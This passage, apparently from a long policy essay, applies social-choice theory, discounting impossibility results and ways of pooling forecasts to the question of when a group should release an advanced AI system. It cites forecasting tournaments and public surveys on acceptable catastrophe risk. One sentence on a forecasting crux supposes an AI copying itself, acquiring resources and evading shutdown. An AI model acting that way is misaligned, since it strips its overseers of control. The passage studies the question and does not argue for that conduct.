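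- Unanimity: the group's ranking satisfies the Pareto condition.
- Time consistency: the group's ranking of two sequences stays the same if both start a year later, and it does not depend on dates at which the two sequences are identical.

The only functions that meet both conditions use the discount rate of one member. If no two members share a rate, the group must rank every sequence as that member does. Economists call such a member a dictator, even if nobody gave them special power. The dictator could be the member with the median rate, for example.

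The proof begins with a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group must discount at a constant rate. It then shows that any rate other than a member's own violates unanimity.

For example, a group that is more patient than all its members, with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, would choose 10.8 units next year over 10 now, although Iris and Pablo would both take the 10. A group that is less patient than all its members can make the opposite mistake, taking the smaller reward now when everyone would rather wait.

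A rate between the members' rates is harder to rule out, and the proof needs three dates. Suppose Iris and Pablo use a discount factor of 0.7, halfway between their own. Under Plan A, they gain 47 now, lose 140 next year and gain 100 the year after.

- Iris values it at 47 − 70 + 25 = 2.
- Pablo values it at 47 − 126 + 81 = 2.
- The group values it at 47 − 98 + 49 = −2.

Iris likes the plan's early gain and Pablo likes its late one. A group that discounts at a rate between theirs gives too much weight to the loss in the middle, so it rejects a plan that both members want. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a plan for any set of different discount rates.

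The theorem does not apply to a choice between single benefits on different dates. If all members prefer one dated benefit to another, a group that uses any discount rate between theirs will prefer it too. Iris and Pablo could therefore use a factor of 0.7 for their original choice and always release at once, or use 0.8 and always wait. The geometric average that Chambers, Echenique and Miller recommend for single payments works for the same reason. But a real release would probably have good and bad effects at many dates, and then any compromise rate could lead the group to choose an option when every member prefers another.

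### Majority votes on plans with several dates

Suppose a third member, Mara, joins with a factor of 0.7. Given a choice between 10 now and 13 next year, she values the later release at 9.1, so she prefers the earlier one, and she and Iris outvote Pablo. They would also outvote him if both dates were ten years later. A majority vote between two dates for a single benefit therefore avoids the reversal. It ignores how much each member gains or loses, so the member with the median rate decides every time.

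The advantage disappears when plans affect several dates. The group could reject any change, adopt Plan A, or adopt Plan B, which brings a gain of 58 now, a loss of 140 next year and a gain of 80 the year after. A release might follow this pattern if it brings early benefits, then an expensive recall, then benefits from the repaired system.

| Plan | Worth to Iris | Worth to Mara | Worth to Pablo |
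|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Plan B | 8 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

Iris and Pablo vote for Plan A over no change. Iris and Mara prefer Plan B to Plan A, and Mara and Pablo prefer no change to Plan B. The votes form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting always allows such cycles if the group has at least three members, no majority shares a discount rate, and the range of possible plans is wide enough. They extend the result to supermajorities and weighted votes. The median voter theorem does not rule out these cycles, because the plans do not lie along a single line. A group can avoid cycles by restricting which plans it votes on, but whoever sets the restriction gains power over the outcome.

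### A pause that the group can vote on again

Iris and Pablo's plan for year ten amounts to a promised pause. Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" plan also relies on a later pause. If the group adds up its members' interests and can vote again when the system is ready, people like Iris will have more influence over that vote than over the original promise.

Whether this shortens or lengthens the pause depends on what the most impatient members want. In Bostrom's model, suppose two people each have 40 years left to live, with discount rates of 1 and 5 percent. The catastrophe probability starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the two choose the date that maximizes their total discounted years.

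| Life after a successful launch | Person who wants the earlier launch | Date planned today | Actual date if they keep recalculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as before | 1% discount rate | 10.4 years | 10.5 years |
| Twice as good | 5% discount rate | 7.7 years | 7.6 years |

In the first case, the more impatient person wants to wait longer, which delays the launch. In the second, this person wants to launch sooner, which brings the date forward. Either way, the date moves by only about seven weeks. Ordinary differences in time preference may therefore do little to disrupt a planned pause, and a large reversal requires members who, like Iris, care much less about the future. These might include officials who face an election or executives who need revenue this year.

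### When each year brings another postponement

A group can also fail to release a system it wants to release. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain the hesitation. A group in this position would postpone the launch each time the date arrived.

Iris and Pablo can fall into this trap even if both are consistent. Suppose a release immediately does an expected harm of 6 to each of them and brings a benefit of 10 a year later. Safety work has stopped making progress, so waiting only postpones the harm and the benefit.

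| Release date | Worth to Iris | Worth to Pablo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | −1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Next year | −0.50 | 2.70 | 2.20 |
| In 2 years | −0.25 | 2.43 | 2.18 |
| In 3 years | −0.13 | 2.19 | 2.06 |
| In 4 years | −0.06 | 1.97 | 1.91 |

Their favourite date is next year. When next year comes, they use the same table again, starting from the first row, so their favourite date is still a year away. They never release the system, although they rate a release this year as better than none.

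The same two people released too early in the first example and never release in this one. Iris has the most influence when a decision is imminent. She wanted an early release in the first example because the benefit came immediately, but here she wants to put it off because the harm comes first. An AI release could follow either pattern. A company may earn money from the first day, while the public faces the danger first and receives new medicines years later.

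Bostrom also describes how deployment could be postponed repeatedly without impatience, if the people who control it are never very old or very sick. A leader aged 45 might want a launch when she is 75, when her health is likely to be failing, and set a date 30 years ahead. Twenty years later, a new leader aged 45 takes over and sets another date 30 years ahead. Each leader's plan is consistent, but each leaves office before the planned date arrives.

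In Iris and Pablo's first example, a new vote restores the influence of the person in a hurry. When leaders succeed one another, those who would soon be in a hurry lose their influence before they can use it. Other kinds of turnover can change plans in either direction. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* cites research from around 1990 on how parties taking turns in government makes public policy time-inconsistent.

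Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, because a rival would release its own system. He worries more about postponement by a single dominant developer, or by an international body with wide discretion over timing. Competition would worsen the opposite problem of ending a pause too early, because it gives a group already tempted to do so another reason. A safeguard suited to competing companies could therefore be wrong for a global authority.

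### Binding the group in advance

The most direct solution is to make the plan binding. Jackson and Yariv conclude that any group without a dictator will reverse its decisions unless it has commitment devices. Iris and Pablo could sign a contract today that requires the extra year of safety work in year ten.

When Iris signs, the delay she accepts is worth less than 0.004 units to her at her discount rate. When the date comes, she loses 3.5 units, because she gets something worth 6.5 instead of 10, while Pablo gains 1.7. The contract thus forces the group to do what it then considers worse, and someone has to explain why the earlier judgement should prevail. Iris's agreement may not be reason enough, because a person who barely cares about the distant future will agree to almost anything that happens then.

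A group bound to a date also can't respond to what it learns. It could instead bind itself to a rule, such as releasing the system only after it passes certain tests. Someone outside the group would still have to enforce the rule and judge whether the system had passed.

The choice of commitment also depends on which failure the group fears. A pause that only a two-thirds majority can lift protects against a hasty release but makes endless postponement more likely. A pause that expires unless a majority renews it has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

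### Weights that change over time

A group can also keep its plans by changing how much weight each member has. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, builds on a distinction that the economist Yoram Halevy drew between three properties:

- Stationarity: today's choice between two dated rewards stays the same if both move back by the same number of years.
- Time invariance: the group treats a choice a given number of years ahead in the same way, whatever the current year.
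- Time consistency: the group's choice between two fixed calendar dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's theorem rules out stationarity for a group without a dictator, but the group can still be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance. Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal made this argument and found a rule for the weights that keeps the group time-consistent. Each year, the group multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor, then rescales the weights so they add up to one.

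Iris and Pablo start with half the weight each, but Iris's share falls to 36 percent after one year and 0.3 percent after ten. The group then values the later release at about 11.7, compared with 10 for releasing at once, so it waits as planned.

This method treats the members unequally. Iris has almost no say by the tenth year, although she is still a member and will live with the result. The decision also depends on how long the committee has existed, which is hard to defend. A new committee with the same two members and equal weights would release the system, while the ten-year-old committee would wait. The rule also doesn't specify how much weight to give a third person who joins in year ten.

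Alcalá shows that such weights can come from a fair exchange. In his model, members divide the consumption that a common stock of capital produces. Impatient members consume more at first and patient members consume more later, so the impatient have already received something in return for their declining weight. An AI release happens to everyone at once, so it cannot be divided this way. Pablo would have to compensate Iris with something else, such as money or influence over an earlier decision.

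### Votes that anticipate later votes

In *Collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal compare time consistency with time invariance in a model of common resources and public goods. A group that insists on time invariance keeps the same weights every year, so it cannot rely on its later decisions to follow its present plan. But it can predict those decisions and take them into account, which the economist Robert Strotz called consistent planning.

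Suppose a release is worth 10 this year, 14 next year and 19 the year after. Iris and Pablo's combined values for these options today are 20, 19.6 and 20.14, so they prefer to wait two years. But next year, releasing immediately will total 28 and waiting another year 26.6, so they will release the system then. If they start waiting without foreseeing this, they end up releasing next year, the option they now consider the worst. If they foresee it, they release the system immediately, which avoids that outcome but leaves no pause.

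In the postponement example, foresight has the opposite effect. Iris and Pablo would release the system this year if refusing meant a delay of four years, because 2.00 is more than 1.91. They would refuse if they expected a release within three years. The expectation that they will act every fourth year is therefore stable, and it prevents them from delaying forever. But the first release could come this year or in any of the next three, depending on what they expect. Each year's group would most like to release the system the following year, so no single expectation is best for every year's group.

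Deng and colleagues find similar complications for the planner in their stopping problem. They start with any rule for when to stop and look for situations where the planner would rather stop sooner, assuming that the rule governs all later decisions. They add those situations to the rule and repeat the process until nothing changes. The result is a rule that no later planner wants to abandon. There may be several such rules. In some of their examples, the best one delays stopping as long as possible. In others, a different rule is best, or no rule is best in every situation. Which of these holds depends on the planner's attitude function and the range of discount rates.

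Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*, suggest that even a simple threshold can be unstable. They study a company whose shareholders have different discount rates. A natural policy is to pay dividends whenever the company's reserves exceed a fixed level. If a planner adds up the shareholders' discounted dividends, exactly one such level is stable. If the planner adds up the logarithms instead, no level is stable, because each payment changes how much weight the planner gives to each shareholder. A group that wants to release an AI system when the risk falls below a fixed threshold could face a similar problem, but nobody has tested this in a model of AI.

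### Counting people in later years

In 2018 the economists Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke proposed another solution, under which a planner must follow a preference only if everyone in every generation shares it. This condition is weaker because a plan that everyone likes today may be unpopular with those who live through it later.

Iris and Pablo both like Plan A today, for example. But two people with the same discount factors who start counting next year would face an immediate loss of 140 and a gain of 100 a year later. Together these are worth −90 to one and −50 to the other. Both would object, so the planner may reject the plan and use a constant discount rate.

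Feng and Ke found that, over a long enough period, a planner who gives some weight to everyone in every generation generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, the planner would always wait a year to increase the value of the release from 10 to 13. The planner would never reverse this decision, but would also wait a year for an increase from 10 to 10.8, when both living members would rather release now. If each year of safety work added 8 percent to the value of a release, the planner would wait forever, even though everyone alive wanted to go ahead.

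This approach may appeal to people who think present voters neglect the future. But, as with Mogensen's method, it is unclear how to count people who will exist only if the release does not cause extinction.

### Averaging dates instead of benefits

The last solution works when only the timing is uncertain. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) consider a reward that arrives at an unknown date. Each member can name a guaranteed arrival date that would be just as good. The group takes a weighted average of these dates, using any weights it chooses, and treats the reward as if it would arrive on the average date.

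Suppose an audit has an equal chance of approving a release now or delaying it by ten years. Iris considers the audit as good as a certain release in 1.0 years, and Pablo considers it as good as one in 3.7 years. (For a yearly discount factor δ, the equivalent delay in years is ln((1 + δ¹⁰)/2) / ln δ.) The average is about 2.4 years, so the group prefers the audit to a certain release in three years. If every date is ten years later, the group compares 12.4 years with 13 and makes the same choice.

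Adding up discounted benefits would have led to a reversal. If the release is worth 1 unit, the audit totals 1.17 today and the certain release totals 0.85. With another ten years' delay, the audit totals 0.236 and the certain release totals 0.254, so the certain release ranks higher.

In Theorem 4, Mu and colleagues prove that averaging dates respects unanimity and keeps choices the same when every option is delayed by the same amount. They also prove that every method with both properties averages dates in this way. They conclude that the earlier impossibility results come from requiring the group to maximise expected discounted utility, as each member does.

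The group gives up that requirement, so its ranking of two gambles can change if a coin toss might replace both with the same third outcome. This may be a modest loss, since many people in experiments prefer a reward on a certain date to one on an uncertain date with the same average, while someone who maximises expected discounted utility should prefer the uncertain date.

A more serious limit for AI is that the theorem covers uncertainty about when a benefit will arrive, but not about whether it will. A group could use the theorem to choose between pauses of unknown length, but it would still have to agree on the probability that the release ends in catastrophe.

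## Forecasters who disagree about the chance of catastrophe

The rules for choosing a date do not give the probability that a release ends in catastrophe, and people who have thought hard about that probability have estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has measured this disagreement since 2022 and tested whether discussion reduces it.

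### A tournament and a long argument

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 forecasters were either superforecasters, people with very accurate records on short-term questions, or experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Everyone made forecasts alone, discussed them with people from their own group, joined a team that mixed the two groups and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

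Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12 percent among experts and 2.1 percent among superforecasters. The organisers had hoped the two groups would converge, but they did not, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts.

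The forecasting questions that have resolved so far do not show whose estimates of catastrophe to believe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, but it happened in July 2025. The experts came closer, but forecasters who did well on the short-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

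In 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

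The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds) that would resolve by 2030. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other or failed to engage with the arguments. The two sides were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

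### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work on AI policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts rather than to each expert's own uncertainty.

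In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked this panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' estimates without a scenario and the median September forecast of four AI models.

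| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' median of 5 percent by 2100 is less than half the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022. The newer panel has different members and includes many people from outside AI research, so the lower median does not show that anyone became less worried.

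Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

A median also hides the spread of opinion. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median estimate was 10 percent, but a quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more.

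Survey results differ partly because surveys define catastrophe differently. In a 2026 study of 272 experts from 37 countries, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. The researchers warned against combining the 24 probabilities into one figure, because the risks overlap and may affect each other.

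Reports can also misstate what forecasters' numbers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented predictions about a vote as probabilities of the scenarios being voted on, and the institute corrected it after readers noticed. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later judge a given scenario closest to reality. A panelist could expect 30 percent of the votes to go to rapid progress without thinking that rapid progress had a 30 percent chance.

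### Three ways to pool the estimates

Suppose a group consults three forecasters, who put the catastrophe probability at 50, 1 and 0.1 percent. The mean is 17 percent and the median is 1 percent. A third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three forecasters' odds are 1, 1/99 and 1/999. The group multiplies them, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability:

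o = (1 × 1/99 × 1/999)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0216

p = o / (1 + o) ≈ 2.1%

This is the geometric mean of odds. A group with a risk threshold of 5 percent would refuse to release the system if it used the arithmetic mean and would release it if it used either of the other rules.

The mean gives the right answer if exactly one forecaster has the correct view and the group has no idea which. Weitzman treated uncertain interest rates the same way. The geometric mean of odds fits better if all three forecasters judge the same evidence and their errors are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. The median needs neither assumption, but it ignores how far the other two forecasts are from the middle one.

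The rules also differ when the group divides a question or learns something new. Suppose the forecasters split catastrophe into extinction and permanent disempowerment. One gives extinction a 49.8 percent chance and disempowerment 0.2 percent, another gives them 0.2 and 0.8 percent, and the third gives each 0.05 percent. The group can pool the estimates for each outcome and then add the two results.

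Suppose instead that the system passes a safety test, and that all three forecasters agree a safe system is ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. Each should then divide their odds that the system is dangerous by ten. The group can either pool these revised estimates or pool the original estimates and revise the result.

| Rule | Catastrophe as a whole | Two outcomes pooled separately, then added | Pooled, then revised after the test | Revised after the test, then pooled |
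|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.0% | 17.0% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

Of the three methods, only the mean gives the same total when the group divides the question into parts, but it is also the only one for which it matters whether the group pools its forecasts before or after revising them. With a risk threshold of 2.5 percent, a group that used the mean would release the system if it pooled first and refuse if it revised first.

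The median forecasts of the experts on the 2026 panel are a 2 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and a 4.2 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Subtracting one from the other does not give the median forecast for other causes, because different people may be in the middle on each question. To find AI's share of the total risk by 2100, the institute calculated the share from each person's forecasts and then took the median, which was 67 percent with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress.

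Forecasters who want to influence the decision can exploit some rules more easily than others. If the most worried forecaster says 99 percent instead of 50, the mean rises to 33 percent and the geometric mean of odds to 9 percent. If the least worried says 0.001 percent instead of 0.1, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.5 percent. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the others said. None of these exaggerations would move the median.

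### Shared and private evidence

All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest estimates. That can be a mistake if the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two reviewers both start with a catastrophe probability of 10 percent. Each then finds a warning sign that is three times as likely in a dangerous system as in a safe one, and raises their estimate to 25 percent. If they found the same sign, the group should also say 25 percent. If they found two independent signs, the group should triple the original odds twice, which gives 50 percent. The reviewers report the same numbers in both cases, so the group has to ask what evidence each of them has.

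Mongin describes a case in which everyone's answer is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the two of them drew an even number of white balls. Someone who drew a white ball puts this at 5 percent, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 5 percent, each of the three rules gives 5 percent. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

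If the two people hear each other's answers, the problem is solved, because each can work out what the other drew. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. The sceptics and the worried experts still disagreed after eight weeks. They were not ideal reasoners, but the size of the remaining gap suggests that they started with different assumptions, which exchanging evidence would not remove.

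Agreement among forecasters can also look more impressive than it is when they share evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's September forecast used four AI models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model does its own web research. But two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and they can find the same articles and earlier forecasts. Their estimates for 2050 still ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

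### When both members want the release

Pooling becomes harder when the members also have different stakes. Suppose Member A puts the catastrophe probability at 30 percent. She would gain 100 units of well-being from a successful release and lose 200 in a catastrophe. Member B puts the probability at 1 percent, and would gain 5 units or lose 400. Their expected gains are

A: 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 200 = 10

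B: 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 400 = 0.95

Both favour release. A planner who averages their probabilities and adds up their stakes gets

0.845 × 105 − 0.155 × 600 ≈ −4.3

and refuses. Like Ruth and Tom, who both voted for release in an earlier example, A and B show what Mongin calls spurious unanimity. A accepts a high risk because she has much to gain. B has little to gain and a great deal to lose, and accepts only because he thinks catastrophe very unlikely. He would refuse at any probability above about 1.2 percent.

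The planner's result becomes clearer if each member's stakes are valued at both probabilities.

| | At A's probability of 30% | At B's probability of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A's stakes | 10 | 97 |
| B's stakes | −116.5 | 0.95 |

A's vote depends on the 10 and B's on the 0.95. The planner gives each member's probability half the weight, so the result is half the sum of all four numbers. The −116.5 determines the planner's decision, although neither member used it to vote. It combines B's large possible loss with A's belief that the loss is fairly likely.

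The planner might be right to include it, since A could be right about the danger. But the refusal also depends on the pooling rule. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 6.2 percent, and at that probability the release has an expected gain of about 61.

### An impossibility and a partial repair

The planner could avoid overruling A and B by adding the expected gains they calculated for themselves, 10 and 0.95. This method always respects unanimity, but it leaves the group without a single estimate of the risk. The planner would treat catastrophe as 30 percent likely when weighing A's interests and 1 percent likely when weighing B's.

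In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that no method of averaging avoids this problem. They considered rules that form the group's probabilities from the members' probabilities alone, and its utilities from the members' utilities alone. They also required the group to adopt any probabilities that all its members share and to respect every unanimous preference. A rule can meet these conditions for all possible beliefs and values only if it takes the group's probabilities from a single member.

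Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. His theorem assumes that the planner and the members all maximise expected utility, and that the members' beliefs and values differ enough. A planner who has to follow every unanimous strict preference must then copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. No solution exists if the planner also has to be indifferent whenever all members are, and to follow any member's preference that no other member opposes.

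The table shows the source of the conflict. To respect unanimity on every possible plan, the planner must value each member's stakes only at that member's own probability. A planner who applies one compromise probability to everyone's stakes also counts the other two numbers, which value each member's stakes at the other member's probability. For some plans, including this one, those two numbers outweigh the two on which the members based their votes.

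Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler offer a partial repair by weakening the Pareto condition so that the planner must follow a unanimous preference only when members assign the same probabilities to the events that matter. The planner may then refuse the release that A and B want. Under this weaker condition, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs.

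The two sets of weights can differ, so a group can give an experienced forecaster more influence over the probability without giving more weight to that person's well-being. In the example, the planner would approve the release if A's estimate had less than about 48 percent of the weight, since the pooled probability would then be below 14.9 percent.

The repair has two drawbacks. The group must use a weighted mean, so its estimate can still depend on whether it pools its members' estimates before or after a safety test. Members may also agree on a probability by accident, as in the urn example, where the two people agree on a probability that an observer should not accept. Mongin used that example to reject a similar restriction, under which unanimity would count only when members agreed about both the relevant probabilities and the relevant utilities.

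### Settling the probability first

A group could instead settle the facts before it votes on values, with forecasters estimating the probability of catastrophe and members then deciding whether the risk is worth taking. Economists whom Mongin calls the "ex post school" hold the related view that unanimous preferences should bind a planner only once everyone accepts the same probabilities.

It helps to ask how large the risk is separately from how much of it to accept, because people can be experts on the risk without having any special right to decide how much of it others should bear. A vote on the release combines the two questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but they could have answered that way either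 because they thought the risk was high or because they were willing to tolerate little of it.

It would also change the vote in the example. A accepts any probability of catastrophe below 33.3 percent, and B accepts any below about 1.2 percent. If they first agreed to use 15.5 percent, A would still vote for release, but B would vote against it. They had been unanimous only because B's estimate of the risk was low, which hid their disagreement about how much risk to accept.

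The ex post school does not say how the planner should find the probability. The sceptics and the worried experts could not agree on one, so a group that consulted them would have to choose a rule for combining their estimates. Their medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. The arithmetic mean of these is about 10 percent, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.7 percent. If the group chooses a rule after seeing these results, members who want a release will support the one that gives the lower number. The group should therefore choose the rule before it asks for the estimates. Prizes for accuracy cannot fully prevent dishonest answers, because nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction.

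*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that forecasts of extinction from AI, unlike most forecasts that governments use, do not come from a validated model or method. It argues that a state must be able to justify its policies to the public and should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument against using a pooled estimate to decide whether to impose a ban. But a government that permits a release also exposes people to a risk they may reasonably reject, and it has no validated estimate showing that the risk is small.

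The forecasts also depend on what people expect governments to do. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone may give a low probability of catastrophe because they expect strict rules. If a government then decided from that low probability that rules were unnecessary, it would remove one of the reasons the probability was low.

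A group needs to know how likely catastrophe would be if it released the system and if it waited. Asking forecasters for probabilities "if there is a pause" and "if there is no pause" may not answer this. If a pause always halved the risk, but governments were much more likely to impose one after alarming test results, forecasters could correctly give a higher probability of catastrophe with a pause than without one, because pauses would tend to happen when the risk was already high.

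| Test results | Chance of these results | Chance of a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 80% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Alarming | 20% | 90% | 20% | 10% |

An accurate forecaster would put the risk at 7.2 percent if there is a pause and 2.5 percent if there is not. Pausing halves the risk, but a careless reader would conclude from these forecasts that it nearly triples it. The group can avoid this mistake by asking what would happen under each policy given the same test results. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts as one of the remaining challenges.

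Even people who agree completely about the facts can support a policy for different reasons. Mongin imagines a bridge that will certainly end a poor country's traditional way of life and make its people more comfortable. Some citizens want the tradition to disappear and put up with the extra comfort, while others want the comfort and regret losing the tradition. All of them support the bridge, but Mongin thinks a planner would still have to decide which reasons to accept.

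Members can decide without agreeing on the probability if every credible estimate is on the same side of their threshold. In Jones's model with 10 percent growth and no medical benefits, a planner with a curvature of 2 accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. The 2022 medians, 0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI experts, are both below that, although they cover the whole period to 2100 rather than a single launch. A planner with a curvature of 3 accepts at most 1.9 percent, which is between the two medians, and would have to decide which group to believe.

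## The public asked how much AI risk is acceptable

Jones and Bostrom derive risk thresholds from assumptions about what people value. A group can also ask people directly how much risk they would accept. Most surveys about AI measure only whether people are worried, not what they would give up to be safer. A few include questions about a level of risk, a length of delay or a preferred pace of development.

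### Australians offered a longer wait for a lower risk

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence put such questions to 933 Australians. Its technical report dates from 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The psychologist Michael Noetel, who worked on the survey, gives the main results. As Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports:

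- 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the catastrophic risk from 5 to 0.5 percent.
- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse a 1 percent catastrophic risk in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

The last question is close to a test of Haggstrom's guess that most people would not accept a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Australians split about evenly on it, though it offered a much smaller gain in lifespan.

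Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year. Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous by skilled forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times by AI experts' estimates. The medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament give similar figures. In a population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. They gave a further 1.7 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which adds about 14 million. Spread over 75 years, the total is about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the toll of aviation. The same calculation with the AI experts' medians gives about 28,000 times the toll of aviation.

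This comparison treats a small chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a steady series of plane crashes, as Jones's planner would. On that basis, the aviation standard would allow an extinction risk of about 1 in 700,000 over 75 years. A 1 percent risk is about 7,000 times higher. Yet at least 44 percent of the sample wanted aviation-level safety and would also accept the 1 percent risk, assuming that everyone answered both questions and that those who did not refuse the risk would accept it. They may have thought the aviation question was about what developers ought to achieve, and the other was about what they would tolerate for a large reward. A group that wanted a single threshold from this survey could defend either number.

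The delay questions show how much added risk people would accept for an earlier release. Someone who would wait ten years to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk would accept at most 0.45 points for each year of earlier release. If the 50-year question offered the same reduction, most respondents would accept at most 0.09 points per year. Bostrom's voter with 40 years left to live and a 3 percent discount rate would accept about 2.2 points to avoid one year of delay when the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent.

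Respondents may not have weighed the length of the delay carefully, since most supported a wait five times as long. They also may not have pictured the benefits Bostrom assumes. Without large benefits, people lose little by waiting, so almost any reduction in risk justifies the delay.

### Voters and AI researchers on the pace of development

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 396 registered US voters and 118 AI researchers the same questions (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). The AI researchers had published at one of three leading machine learning conferences. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms over the next decade or two, from lost privacy to human extinction. They then chose whether AI progress should accelerate, continue at its current rate, slow down or stop in "an indefinite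 pause".

Voters thought the harms were more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and significantly more of them wanted to slow or pause development. Both groups thought outcomes such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would be worse. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks.

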